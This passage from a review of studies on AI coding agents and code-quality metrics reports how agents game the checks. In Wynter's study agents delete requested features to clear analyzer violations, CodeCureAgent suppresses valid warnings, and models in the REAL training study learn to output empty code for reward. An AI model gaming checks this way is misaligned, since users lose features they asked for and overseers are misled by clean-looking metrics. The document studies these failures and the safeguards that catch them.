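Both studies compared a single first attempt with a loop that calls the model many times. A team could instead use those calls to make several independent attempts and keep the best one. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared ten techniques with this alternative.

The main experiment used four models: Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's Gemma 4. Six of the techniques worked through prompts and feedback:

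- an instruction to write good code
- a plan before coding
- an analyzer loop
- self-critique
- a separate reviewer
- retrieved style guides and examples of secure code

Three more techniques trained the Gemma models, partly on analyzer results. The tenth technique, best-of-n, was the baseline for the others. Kadam gave each technique 4, 8 or 16 calls per task and also tested the prompts with a single call.

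With four calls, best-of-n writes four programs, drops those that fail the examples in the task description, and keeps the one with the fewest warnings, weighted by severity. The analyzer loop writes one program and revises it up to three times. It shows the model at most three warnings per revision, security first, and keeps a revision only if the examples still pass and the warnings decrease. Both methods use the same analyzers, so the comparison shows whether revising code in response to warnings works better than choosing between finished programs.

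The table shows maintainability issues per thousand lines of code and a judge model's score for readability and maintainability, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Issues: one call | Issues: best of four | Issues: loop | Judge: one call | Judge: best of four | Judge: loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
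| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

The loop left about half as many issues as best-of-n on every model, and it still left fewer with 8 and 16 calls. Nine other models showed the same pattern at four calls. But these counts come from SonarQube, which imports reports from the same analyzers that drive the loop.

The advantage mostly disappeared on measures that don't use those reports. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rated the loop's code below that of best-of-n on all four models, but above a single attempt on three of them. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, rated it clearly lower on three models and clearly higher on none. Kadam and a colleague rated a sample of the programs without knowing which technique had produced them. Their average for the loop was 0.14 points lower, which is within the margin of error of 0.26.

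Cognitive complexity was clearly lower with the loop on one model, clearly higher on another and about the same on the other two. Compared with best-of-n, the loop reduced the share of programs with a security warning by 17 to 22 percentage points. But when Kadam ran tests and real attacks against the programs, the share that both worked and resisted the attacks did not clearly differ between the two methods on any model.

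The human ratings point to a Goodhart effect. Kadam's own ratings of 440 programs had a correlation of −0.81 with the number of maintainability issues, so programs with fewer issues generally got higher ratings. Yet halving the issues through the loop did not raise the ratings. The correlation may come partly from program length. If so, a model can remove warnings without changing what made the program hard to read.

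Best-of-n also selects for few warnings. On both Gemma models, the program it chose from four candidates passed hidden tests slightly less often than a single attempt, and the pass rate fell further with more candidates. The regressional variant of Goodhart's law would predict this, although the fall at four candidates was within the margin of error. Kadam therefore recommends comparing any technique with both a single attempt and best-of-n.

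None of the other five prompt and feedback techniques consistently beat best-of-n either. On the independent measures, best-of-n matched or beat each of them in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, and matched or beat the loop in 15. With a single call, telling the model to write good code raised the number of issues by 4 to 7 per thousand lines on every model.

In a second experiment, Kadam ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Only one beat best-of-n on its main target by more than the margin of error, and chance alone would produce about two such wins. Twenty-two did clearly worse than best-of-n.

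### Correctness on old and new tasks

Kadam measured correctness on several sets of tasks. HumanEval+ has 164 short Python functions that have been public for years, so the models have probably seen solutions in training. The contests in the next table took place after all four models had finished training. The figures are percentages of programs that passed the hidden tests.

| Model | HumanEval+: one call | HumanEval+: best of four | HumanEval+: loop | New contests: one call | New contests: best of four | New contests: loop |
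|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4 | 98.1 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 21.9 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1 | 94.0 | 86.1 | 27.7 | 29.1 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89.2 | 86.4 | 84.1 | 23.0 | 24.1 | 22.3 |

On HumanEval+, the loop lowered the pass rate of Gemma 4 31B by 9.94 points compared with a single call. The loop checked every revision against the examples in the task, but the hidden tests cover far more cases, so a revision can pass the examples and still break something else.

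On the new contests, the loop made no clear difference for any model, but a team that saw only the HumanEval+ result would conclude that clearing warnings breaks about one working program in ten. Kadam gives two other possible explanations for the HumanEval+ loss. If a model remembers a correct solution, a revision can hardly improve it and may break it. And a model that already passes 96% of the tasks has much more room to fall than to rise. Neither explanation would apply to most new features that a team asks an agent to write. Self-critique also lowered the same model's score, by 11.1 points, so the loss was not specific to analyzers.

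The contests alone cannot rule out a loss of this kind. Gemma 4 31B solved only 28% of them, so breaking one working program in ten would lower its score by about 3 points, less than the margin of error of about 6. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, provides better evidence. Kadam used only problems published after Gemma 4's training, and the same model improved clearly on these, from 69.9% with one call to 79.5% with the loop.

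The loop did worse on DeepSWE, which is closer to the work coding agents do. Its 113 tasks require long changes to real codebases, and the agent received the analyzer's warnings between complete runs. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.2% of the tasks in a single run and 66.2% with the loop, a clear drop. For the other three models in the main experiment, the differences were within the margin of error.

Kadam ran DeepSWE on thirteen models. The loop scored below a single run on eleven and below best-of-n on all thirteen, by 0.1 to 9.1 points. Many of these differences could individually be due to chance, but their consistent direction suggests that the loop slightly lowers scores in agent work. Part of the gap to best-of-n probably exists because best-of-n uses the project's visible tests to choose among four complete runs.

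### What other studies measured

Kadam's review of 628 studies from July 2021 to October 2026 suggests that such side effects would often go unnoticed. The studies tested ways to make AI-written code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 70 of them (11%) measured any of these qualities besides the one they were trying to improve, while 526 measured correctness.

The review counts 561 results in which a technique improved its target. Correctness also improved in 257 of them. It was unchanged, mixed or worse in 143, and the studies did not report it in 161.

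In loops that use tool feedback, correctness was preserved mainly where a test or similar acceptance rule could reject a revision. In most loops without such a rule, correctness either fell or was not measured. CodeCureAgent, for example, repairs SonarQube warnings and accepts a change only if the project builds, the tests pass and the warning disappears without causing new ones. Without these checks, it would have accepted 249 incorrect fixes.

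Code that passes its tests and an analyzer may still not satisfy a reviewer. In a study of another repair tool, CORE, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed the security analyzer CodeQL. A model can also clear a warning by deleting the flagged code or silencing the rule.

The measured improvement also depends heavily on which analyzer is used for the final measurement. One loop in the review used Bandit's warnings to repair GPT-4's code. The share of vulnerable programs fell by about 33 percentage points according to Bandit, but by about 10 according to CodeQL. A team that evaluates a loop with the same analyzer that guides the repairs may therefore greatly overestimate the improvement.

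These counts cover what researchers reported but do not measure the size of the effects. More than half of the studies were preprints. A language model extracted the counts from the papers, and a person who checked a sample disagreed with about a fifth of its judgments on whether a quality had improved or worsened. Errors at that rate would not change the finding that few studies examined qualities other than the one they targeted.

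### When a loop is worth running

Feeding static-analysis warnings back to a model removes real defects. In Blyth and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o added every missing time limit on network requests. It also fixed 91% of the places where a program opened a file without stating its text encoding, a mistake that can garble text on another computer. Rules like these check for the defect directly, so a model can hardly satisfy them without improving the code.

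Loops also apply rules consistently. In Kadam's main experiment, the loop cut maintainability issues per thousand lines by 61 to 64% for every model, from the weakest to the strongest. This consistency helps a team that wants one style across its codebase, whether or not it makes any single function easier to read. Fewer issues may also save later agents a little work, since Trivedi and Schmitt's agent used slightly fewer tokens on cleaner code.

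The checks take little compute because an analyzer doesn't run the program. Most of the compute goes to the additional model calls, and a loop often needs only a few of them. Many of the programs in the experiment by Blyth and colleagues stopped improving after the third or fourth round.

The loop also produced some gains over a single attempt on a measure that is independent of the analyzer. On BaxBench, a test of web applications that counts a program only if it works and withstands attacks, the two Gemma models improved by 5 to 6 points. But best-of-n improved them by about 7 points with the same number of calls. Best-of-n also uses the analyzer, so Kadam's results are not evidence against analyzers. They suggest that a team can get much of the benefit by using warnings to choose between finished programs, and that a loop makes most sense for rules the team wants followed for their own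 sake.

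## Clearing a violation by deleting or silencing the code

An agent told to revise code until an analyzer reports no warnings can get there without repairing anything, by deleting the offending code or stopping the analyzer from scanning it. The same loophole exists in training, where an empty program would get a perfect score for having no warnings.

Suppose the delivery shop has a layering rule that files describing data must not import from the files that run the business. An agent adds this file, which breaks the rule.

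```python
# schemas/parcel.py
from services.limits import max_weight

class Parcel:
    def __init__(self, weight):
        if weight > max_weight():
            raise ValueError("parcel too heavy")
        self.weight = weight
```

The analyzer reports one violation, on the import. Any of four changes would clear it.

| Change | Violations reported | Forbidden import gone | File still exists | Heavy parcels rejected |
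|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the weight check into the service that accepts orders | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the file | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Delete the import and the weight check | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Add a comment that makes the analyzer skip the import | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |

New code is the easiest to delete because often nothing else in the project depends on it yet, so removing it doesn't break the build or any existing test. A gate that requires zero violations and passing tests could therefore accept the deletion, even though the user loses the feature they asked for.

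### How often agents delete the feature

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 30 pull requests for ten open-source projects in five programming languages. Each pull request added a small, plausible feature. Twenty-five contained 31 planted defects between them, and the other five were correct. Most of the defects broke a project rule that an agent could not infer from the changed code alone, such as a ban on console output in service code or a requirement that every new command have a test.

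Claude Code worked on every pull request with three models: the small Claude Haiku 4.5, the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the large Claude Fable 5.1. Each model made five attempts per pull request in each of three workflows:

- **Alone.** The agent reviewed the change against the project's conventions and fixed any problems it found.
- **Findings.** The agent fixed the violations reported by CodeAssure, a commercial checker from the company Wynter works for. Each finding gave the location and the goal of the repair, but no patch.
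- **Findings and deletion check.** The checker also reported when the agent had removed a file that the pull request had added.

In the two workflows with findings, the agent got one more session if violations remained after its first attempt. The run then ended regardless of the result, so this setup was stricter than an advisory report but weaker than a gate. The agents could not edit the projects' rule files, so they could not loosen the rules.

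A separate program scored the final code. It counted a defect as repaired only if the defect was gone and every non-test file that the pull request had added still existed and contained code. If the defect was gone but any of those files was missing or empty, the program recorded the feature as removed. Wynter later built nearly all the repaired versions and checked them for features that the agent had removed in other ways. The table covers the 25 defective pull requests, with 125 runs per row.

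| Model | Workflow | Defect gone | Runs with feature removed | Repaired | Repaired, compiles and keeps its feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Alone | 38% | 13 | 28% | 26% |
| Haiku | Findings | 86% | 19 | 71% | 54% |
| Haiku | Findings and deletion check | 91% | 7 | 86% | 69% |
| Sonnet | Alone | 72% | 31 | 47% | 46% |
| Sonnet | Findings | 97% | 29 | 74% | 70% |
| Sonnet | Findings and deletion check | 96% | 2 | 94% | 90% |
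| Fable | Alone | 80% | 44 | 45% | 45% |
| Fable | Findings | 100% | 17 | 86% | 85% |
| Fable | Findings and deletion check | 100% | 0 | 100% | 93% |

Working alone, the largest model removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs, more often than either smaller model. More than half of these removals came from pull requests that broke an architecture rule, usually in a new file. Wynter suggests that a more capable agent may be more willing to take large actions, but did not test this. The pull requests were small additions that an agent could delete whole, so removal rates may be lower for changes spread across existing code.

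The agents that worked alone deleted features under a general instruction to fix any problems, with no metric enforced. When the agents received findings but no deletion check, removals rose somewhat for Haiku, barely changed for Sonnet and fell from 44 to 17 for Fable. So telling agents about specific violations did not generally make them delete more. However, each finding included a description of what a proper repair should achieve, which may have steered the agents toward rewriting the code. A gate that prints only a count could lead to more deletions.

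The agents also removed features when they worked from an ordinary AI review. Wynter gave Haiku and Sonnet comments from GitHub's Copilot code reviewer. Haiku removed the feature in 13 of its 72 runs and Sonnet in 9 of its 72. Neither model's repair rate clearly differed from its rate when working alone.

Agents also changed code that was already correct. On the five pull requests without defects, Fable working alone deleted the feature in 5 of 25 runs and made unnecessary edits in the other 20. Sonnet edited the code in all 25 runs and Haiku in 16. Jiang and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they repeatedly asked agents to refactor code, and most of the edits were superficial rewrites that made the code longer but no better. In the workflows with findings, the checker reported nothing on the correct pull requests, and the agents always left the code alone. But they had been told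 to fix the findings, so the difference may come from the instructions rather than the checker.

The large gains in repair rates would probably be smaller in a project whose written rules are incomplete. The checker's configuration included the kinds of rules that the planted defects broke, and the checker detected all 31 defects, though some only in part. Nine free analyzers with standard settings detected 8 between them. The gains therefore show how useful it is to tell an agent about rules it doesn't know.

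### A second metric to guard the first

The deletion check is a second metric that makes it harder for agents to satisfy the first by simply deleting code. Turning it off raised the number of runs with a removed feature from 7 to 19 for Haiku, from 2 to 29 for Sonnet and from 0 to 17 for Fable. This is the cleanest comparison in Wynter's study because the two workflows differ only in the check. The share of runs in which the defect disappeared hardly changed, so the check led agents to repair code they would otherwise have deleted.

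The benefit is smaller if a repair must also compile and keep its feature. By this measure, the check raised the repair rate from 54 to 69% for Haiku and from 70 to 90% for Sonnet. Fable's gain, from 85 to 93%, could be due to chance. Nine of Fable's rewrites in one project did not compile, but the agents had no compiler and could not run tests, so they could not notice. Agents with these tools would probably have fixed many such errors, and might also have deleted more or less code. The check also raised the cost per change by 13 to 42%, and more runs needed a second session.

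Nine runs ended with the feature removed despite the check. In six of them, the checker reported the deletion but the agent did not restore the feature. In two others, the checker missed the deletion. In the last, Haiku emptied the file instead of deleting it, which the check does not cover.

Because the check looks at files, an agent can also satisfy it by deleting behavior inside a file. Two of the Python pull requests contained a forbidden import much like the one in `parcel.py`. In 21 runs, the agent deleted the validator that needed the import and kept the rest of the file. This satisfied the layering rule, and the scoring program recorded a repair, but nothing validated the data any more.

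Eight of these 21 runs took place with the deletion check on. They make up 11% of the Python repairs in that workflow, compared with 10% in all the other workflows together. The check doesn't seem to have made agents more likely to do this, but it didn't stop them either. Wynter recommends extending the check to deleted functions and validators. Held-out tests of the new behavior would be a more general safeguard, since they fail no matter how the agent removed that behavior. Wynter ran no such tests, because most of the planted features were too small to have testable behavior.

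A team could also block deletion. In an earlier study by Wynter, agents needed a person's approval to delete a file, and nobody was there to give it. Agents with the same checker repaired 91 to 100% of the defects. That study used different changes and an older Sonnet model, so these rates do not show whether blocking deletion works better than reporting it.

Neither approach helps if the list of findings is incomplete. In one pull request, a shared function gained a required parameter that four existing calls did not supply, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs with the deletion check on, Haiku fixed the reported call and stopped. The checker then reported nothing, although three calls were still broken. Working alone, Haiku had fixed all four calls in every run.

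Sonnet and Fable avoided the problem by giving the parameter a default value, which fixed every call at once. The checker has since been changed to report all four calls, but any analyzer can miss some instances of a problem. When that happens, an agent that treats zero findings as the goal may do worse than one that has to find the instances on its own.

### When the score counts deletion as success

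The choice of score can reverse a comparison between models. If a run counts as a success whenever the defect is gone, Fable working alone scores 80% and Sonnet 72%. If the feature must also survive, Fable scores 45% and Sonnet 47%. Fable's apparent lead came entirely from deleted features. Sonnet's lead under the stricter score is three runs out of 125, too small to show that it is better at repairs.

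Scoring only whether the defect was gone would also have hidden most of the deletion check's benefit. Without the check, the defect was gone in 86 to 100% of runs, depending on the model, close to the 91 to 100% with it. Wynter therefore recommends that studies report deletion as a separate outcome. A team that judges a repair tool by the number of warnings left also can't tell repairs from deletions.

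Wynter published the outcome of every run, so anyone can recompute these figures, but the agents' code changes are available only under a confidentiality agreement. The team that built the checker also wrote the scoring program, though the two are separate pieces of software. All three models come from the same company.

### Silencing a false alarm or a real one

An analyzer's documentation sometimes recommends deleting code that should stay. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a Java project in which SonarQube reported a private field as unused. The rule's documentation says to remove such fields, but a library was generating code that used this one, so removing it would have broken the program.

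The right response to a false alarm like this is usually a suppression, which is a comment or annotation in the code that makes the analyzer ignore a warning. An agent can also use a suppression to silence a correct warning.

CodeCureAgent, the repair tool from the previous section, uses one agent to read the rule's documentation and the surrounding code and classify each warning as valid or a false alarm. A second agent then repairs the code for valid warnings and suppresses false alarms. Joos and colleagues ran the tool with GPT-4.1 mini on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects, and it classified 304 as false alarms.

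They inspected the results for 291 warnings, one for each rule in the data. The tool had classified 100 of these as false alarms, but 19 of those were valid. It made the opposite mistake, treating a false alarm as valid, only 5 times. Of the 205 valid warnings in the sample, the tool therefore wrongly classified about 9% as false alarms to suppress. This rate may not hold for everyday work, because rare rules count as much as common ones in the sample and the model is small by current standards.

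Of the 304 suppressions, 303 passed the tool's build, tests and repeat scan, so these checks gave almost no protection against this mistake. A suppression comment does not change what the program does, so it is unlikely to fail a test, and it passes the repeat scan because it is written to remove the warning.

Suppressions also differ in scope. In SonarQube, the comment `//NOSONAR` silences every warning on one line. The annotation `@SuppressWarnings` can silence one rule for a whole class, including code added later. Joos and colleagues therefore told their agent to prefer the single-line comment.

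Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, found 59 cases in the histories of ten Python projects where a suppression came to hide additional warnings that the developers may never have seen. In one file, a suppression near the top hid 3 warnings at first and later hid 56 more, all at least 264 lines further down.

### How often agents suppress warnings

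No published study appears to have counted suppression comments in agent-written commits, so nobody knows how often agents use them to get past a gate. The available evidence covers codebases in general, one tool that suppresses warnings by design, and a related shortcut in TypeScript.

As a baseline that is not specific to agents, Hu and colleagues found 7,357 suppressions in 46 popular Python projects, or 1.1 per thousand lines. They also examined why developers had suppressed or declined to fix warnings in open-source and student projects. In 34% of cases the warning was a false alarm, in 27% developers deliberately left a correct warning unfixed, and in 21% the analyzer was poorly configured, for example with a complexity limit of 4.

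For these reasons, a suppression is not in itself a sign of gaming. The number of suppressions is also a poor measure of how many problems they hide. In the ten projects that Hu and colleagues studied in detail, 50.8% of suppressions no longer hid any warning, often because someone had fixed the code and left the comment behind.

An agent can legitimately add hundreds of suppressions in one session. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) used agents to add type information to two old JavaScript codebases. The agents cleared all 633 type errors in about 20 minutes, but on average they added 409 suppression comments to do so. They were told not to change how the programs behaved, and a hook compared the resulting code with the original after each edit.

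Pohle classified 383 of the comments as necessary under these conditions. The other 26 were avoidable, in some cases because the agent had silenced an error everywhere it appeared instead of once at its source. Where the error pointed to a real bug, the comment marked it for a person to review. This is a reasonable way to introduce type checking without risking new faults. But a dashboard that shows only the number of remaining errors would show zero, just as it would if the agents had fixed all 633.

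The closest measurement of agents' everyday behavior counts how often they add TypeScript's `any` type, which turns off type checking for a value. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 agent-written and 269 human-written pull requests that changed types. Agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average, and humans 0.24 times.

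Part of this ninefold gap may come from differences in the work. The figures are per pull request, not per line, and the agents used about twice as many different advanced type features as the humans did, so they may have written more code that involved types. The pattern also varied by agent, with GitHub Copilot removing `any` more often than it added it. Lee and colleagues did not examine whether users had asked for strict types, so their results do not show whether a type-checking gate makes agents use `any` more.

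### Requiring a written reason

A team cannot sensibly ban suppressions, because an agent would then have to rewrite correct code to satisfy false alarms. One compromise is to let the agent suppress a warning if it writes down why. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, the developer replaced the linter's standard message about `any` with advice to weigh the benefit of a proper type against the clutter it would add. If the agent decided against a type, it had to suppress the warning for that line only and give its reason, as in this comment:

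```typescript
// eslint-disable-next-line @typescript-eslint/no-explicit-any -- courier API publishes no types
```

The developer found that the agent's exceptions, both suppressed warnings and raised limits, were a good place to start a code review. They show where the agent chose not to follow a rule, which a reviewer couldn't tell from a warning count of zero.

A short reason can be enough for a reviewer to check a suppression. In one of the Java projects that Joos and colleagues used, a method that checks whether one version is newer than another calls the opposite comparison with the arguments swapped. SonarQube reported the swap as a likely mistake. CodeCureAgent suppressed the warning with the comment `//NOSONAR Intentional param inversion`, and a reviewer can confirm from the names of the two methods that the swap is intentional.

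But an agent that has to justify a suppression can still be wrong. CodeCureAgent had to answer three questions about each warning and explain its verdict, and it still silenced valid warnings. In 11 of its 24 wrong classifications, the verdict contradicted information the agent had already collected. A gate can check that a comment contains a reason but not that the reason is true. "Not relevant here" would pass, so the requirement helps mainly if somebody reads the reasons.

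A team can report the number of new suppressions and any changes to the analyzer's settings alongside the number of warnings. This would distinguish a change that fixes ten warnings from one that hides them. A strict limit on new suppressions would be riskier, because it could push agents back toward deleting code or rewriting it for no benefit.

Old suppressions also need occasional review, since they can hide new problems. Pylint can list those that no longer hide anything, but does not do so by default. The clutter suppressions add is a lesser concern, at least for agents. When Trivedi and Schmitt removed suppression comments and similar markers from their paired codebases, the difference in agents' token use between the clean and messy versions stayed about the same.

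## Instructions, reports, blocks and training rewards

A team that wants less complex functions can ask for them in the prompt, show the agent complexity scores for its code, or reject code above a complexity limit. A company that trains models can also make low complexity part of the training reward.

| Use of the metric | What the agent gets | If the code misses the target | What it can change |
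|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A rule in words | Nothing happens | The code in this task |
| Advisory report | A measurement | The agent may finish anyway | The code in this task |
| Block | A measurement and a refusal | The agent tries again or the task stays unfinished | The code in this task, and which code the team accepts |
| Training reward | A score for each attempt | Similar code becomes less likely | The model itself |

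Only the training reward changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If a team drops its complexity limit, an agent that split `shipping` because of the limit has no further reason to split such functions. A model whose training rewarded low complexity will probably keep splitting them, even in projects that use no metrics. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by running the model with no instruction, report or gate and checking whether it still splits functions.

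### Written instructions

SlopCodeBench tested the effect of instructions over a series of changes. The benchmark has 36 problems, split into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it later. The specification covers only the commands and the output, and the agent never sees the tests, so it chooses the design itself.

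Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models with a prompt that asked only for a program meeting the specification. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8% of stages. No model completed a whole problem. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%.

In one run, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. One shared helper would have removed most of the repetition.

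For comparison, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python repositories at up to 30 points in their histories.

| Measure | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion index | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The growth rates are hard to compare. A step for the agent is a whole new feature, while a step for a repository is the gap between two sampled commits. One change also barely moves the average of a large, mature project. The difference in the scores themselves is more convincing, since repositories with few users and those with many had similar scores.

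Three of the models were also run with two longer prompts. The "anti-slop" prompt lists things to avoid, such as huge functions, heavy nesting, trivial wrappers and needless error handling. The "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages fully passed | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Basic | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
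| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Basic | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

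The anti-slop prompt lowered erosion by 34 to 58% and verbosity by 28 to 36%, averaged over all stages. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the initial reduction, with "up to a third" for both measures in the abstract but up to 62.3% for erosion and 34.8% for verbosity in a later summary. The averages over all stages are safer to use because they follow from the paper's table.

The prompts made the agents' initial code cleaner but generally did not slow the decline, which continued at about 1.3 percentage points per stage. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from the first stage to the last with the anti-slop prompt. The two prompts raised the cost per stage by an average of 12.1%.

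The share of stages fully passed fell on average by 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt (2.3 in the paper's introduction) and by 3.6 points with the plan-first prompt. But a 2.4-point drop is only about five of the 196 stages, and each model had one run per prompt, so chance could explain much of it. The plan-first prompt, though, raised the pass rate on core-feature tests by 0.8 points.

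The complexity reports in the Chapados study did stop the build-up on this benchmark. Agents in both studies got their instructions again at every stage, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that large functions grow by a branch or two at a time, and a prompt that forbids huge functions doesn't specify which edit goes too far. A report identifies the function and includes its score. The studies used different models, but the reminder arm also suggests that advice alone is often not enough, since it left one model's erosion at 0.70.

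However, slower erosion may not help the next change much. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next stage (−0.02), and a weak one with the cost of that stage (0.17). Line count correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50).

Instructions also did little to improve short programs written in a single call. In Kadam's experiment, the single-call instruction that raised the number of analyzer issues barely changed complexity or the judges' scores.

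A specific rule may work better than a general request. In *From prompt rules to failing tests*, the developer Glenn Gillen describes a test with a small Python service and a few hundred agent sessions. The rule barred code that handles web requests from using the data storage code directly. Current models mostly followed written rules, although Gillen had expected agents to forget them. Models from the previous generation, given the same instruction file, broke them almost every time. Models from the two companies in the test also responded differently.

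Sessions that broke the architecture rule still passed every functional test and ended with a clean summary, so only a separate check could reveal the violation. This is one person's test of one rule, but it suggests that a team should measure how often its current model breaks a rule before building a gate for it.

### What a refusal adds

No controlled study appears to have compared blocking with reporting across several metrics. The experiments described so far mostly used reports, or loops that required a few more attempts and then accepted the code. The added effect of blocking therefore has to be inferred mainly from how it works.

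A block first needs a way to return its finding to the agent. Gillen distinguishes a gate from a repair loop, which returns the finding to the agent and lets it try again within a set budget. A failed check on a pull request is only a gate. Unless something passes the failure message to an agent, the change waits for a person.

Suppose a team's code has 1,000 violations. On the first attempt, the agent repairs 500 and evades another 100, for example by deleting the code. If the check only reports violations, the agent may then finish and leave the other 400 in place, but if the check blocks it from finishing, it gets two more attempts at them. The table compares two possibilities for those later attempts.

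| Policy | Repaired | Evaded | Left visible | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report, one attempt | 500 | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| Block, later attempts go as well as the first | 780 | 156 | 0 | 64 |
| Block, later attempts repair 10% and evade 30% | 564 | 292 | 0 | 144 |

If later attempts are as good as the first, the block is a clear improvement, but if the remaining violations are the hard ones, the block adds 64 repairs and 192 evasions. In both cases the accepted code shows no violations, whereas after a report the 400 remaining violations would still be visible.

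Jiang and colleagues repeatedly requested refactoring, and Blyth and colleagues used an analyzer loop. Both studies suggest that later attempts achieve less, but neither measured whether agents then turned to evasion. Wynter's agents sometimes deleted features even without a strict gate, so evasion doesn't require many refusals.

Repeated attempts also use up model calls. The team could instead use those calls to make several independent attempts and keep the best one. This often did as well as a repair loop when Kadam gave both the same number of calls. A block that makes the agent start afresh each time is somewhat similar, but it keeps the first program to pass, so it selects for whatever makes a program pass, including luck and missing features.

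Unfinished tasks can make a gate look better than it is. For example, an agent might get 90% of 80 easy tasks right and 40% of 20 hard ones, so that without a gate, 80 of its 100 changes work. If the gate leaves half of the hard tasks unfinished and changes nothing else, 76 of the 90 accepted changes work. The success rate among accepted changes rises from 80% to 84%, although the team has four fewer working changes.

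### Metrics as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. If a loophole raises the score, the model has thousands of attempts to find it, and each success makes the model more likely to use it again.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, saw this when they rewarded quality alone. In early experiments, their model learned to produce empty code or comments. Their method, REAL, therefore combines two scores:

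reward = α · quality + (1 − α) · function

Here, quality is 1 if the analyzer finds no problems and 0 otherwise, function is the share of unit tests the program passes, and α sets the balance between them. Code that does not run gets −1.

The researchers compared this reward with each of its two parts on Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and the largest (7 billion) on a set of Python programming problems. The quality check was MyPy, which looks for missing or inconsistent type information.

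| Training | 0.5B: tests | 0.5B: check | 0.5B: both | 7B: tests | 7B: check | 7B: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 21.8 | 5.0 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| None, prompt asks for maintainable code | 18.9 | 18.9 | 6.0 | 56.5 | 23.1 | 16.0 |
| Reward for tests only | 25.1 | 17.3 | 7.5 | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| Reward for quality only | 4.4 | 99.8 | 4.4 | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| Reward for both | 30.6 | 95.6 | 29.1 | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

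After training with the quality reward, the small model passed the quality check almost every time but rarely solved the problem. The large model lost only 2.5 points on the tests and produced five times as many programs that passed both the tests and the check. A reward for quality alone is therefore risky but does not always lead to empty programs. Perhaps the large model could already write working code and only had to add the type information, while the small one earned more reward by writing code that did not solve the problem.

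Adding the tests repaired most of the damage but left some incentive to write clean code that doesn't work. Yao and colleagues describe averaging the two scores, so a clean program that runs but passes no tests earns 0.5, the same as a program that passes every test but has one violation. A model that can't solve a problem therefore still scores highest by writing clean code that runs.

The table also compares an instruction with a reward for the same metric, which is rare. Asking the large model for maintainable code raised its pass rate on the check by about 7 points, while the combined reward raised it by about 76. But the prompt was only a general request, and the trained model had received the analyzer's results on many programs.

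Training only on tests can also produce a Goodhart effect. On tasks that involve database queries, it raised the 7B model's test score from 65% to 87% but lowered the share of its programs without a detected security problem from 88% to 6%. Training with the combined reward brought the model to 86% on the tests and 100% on the security check.

REAL's main weakness is that it uses the same analyzers to compute the reward and to measure final quality. The results show that the models learned to satisfy MyPy. Type information can help later developers, but the study has no measure of maintainability that was withheld from training.

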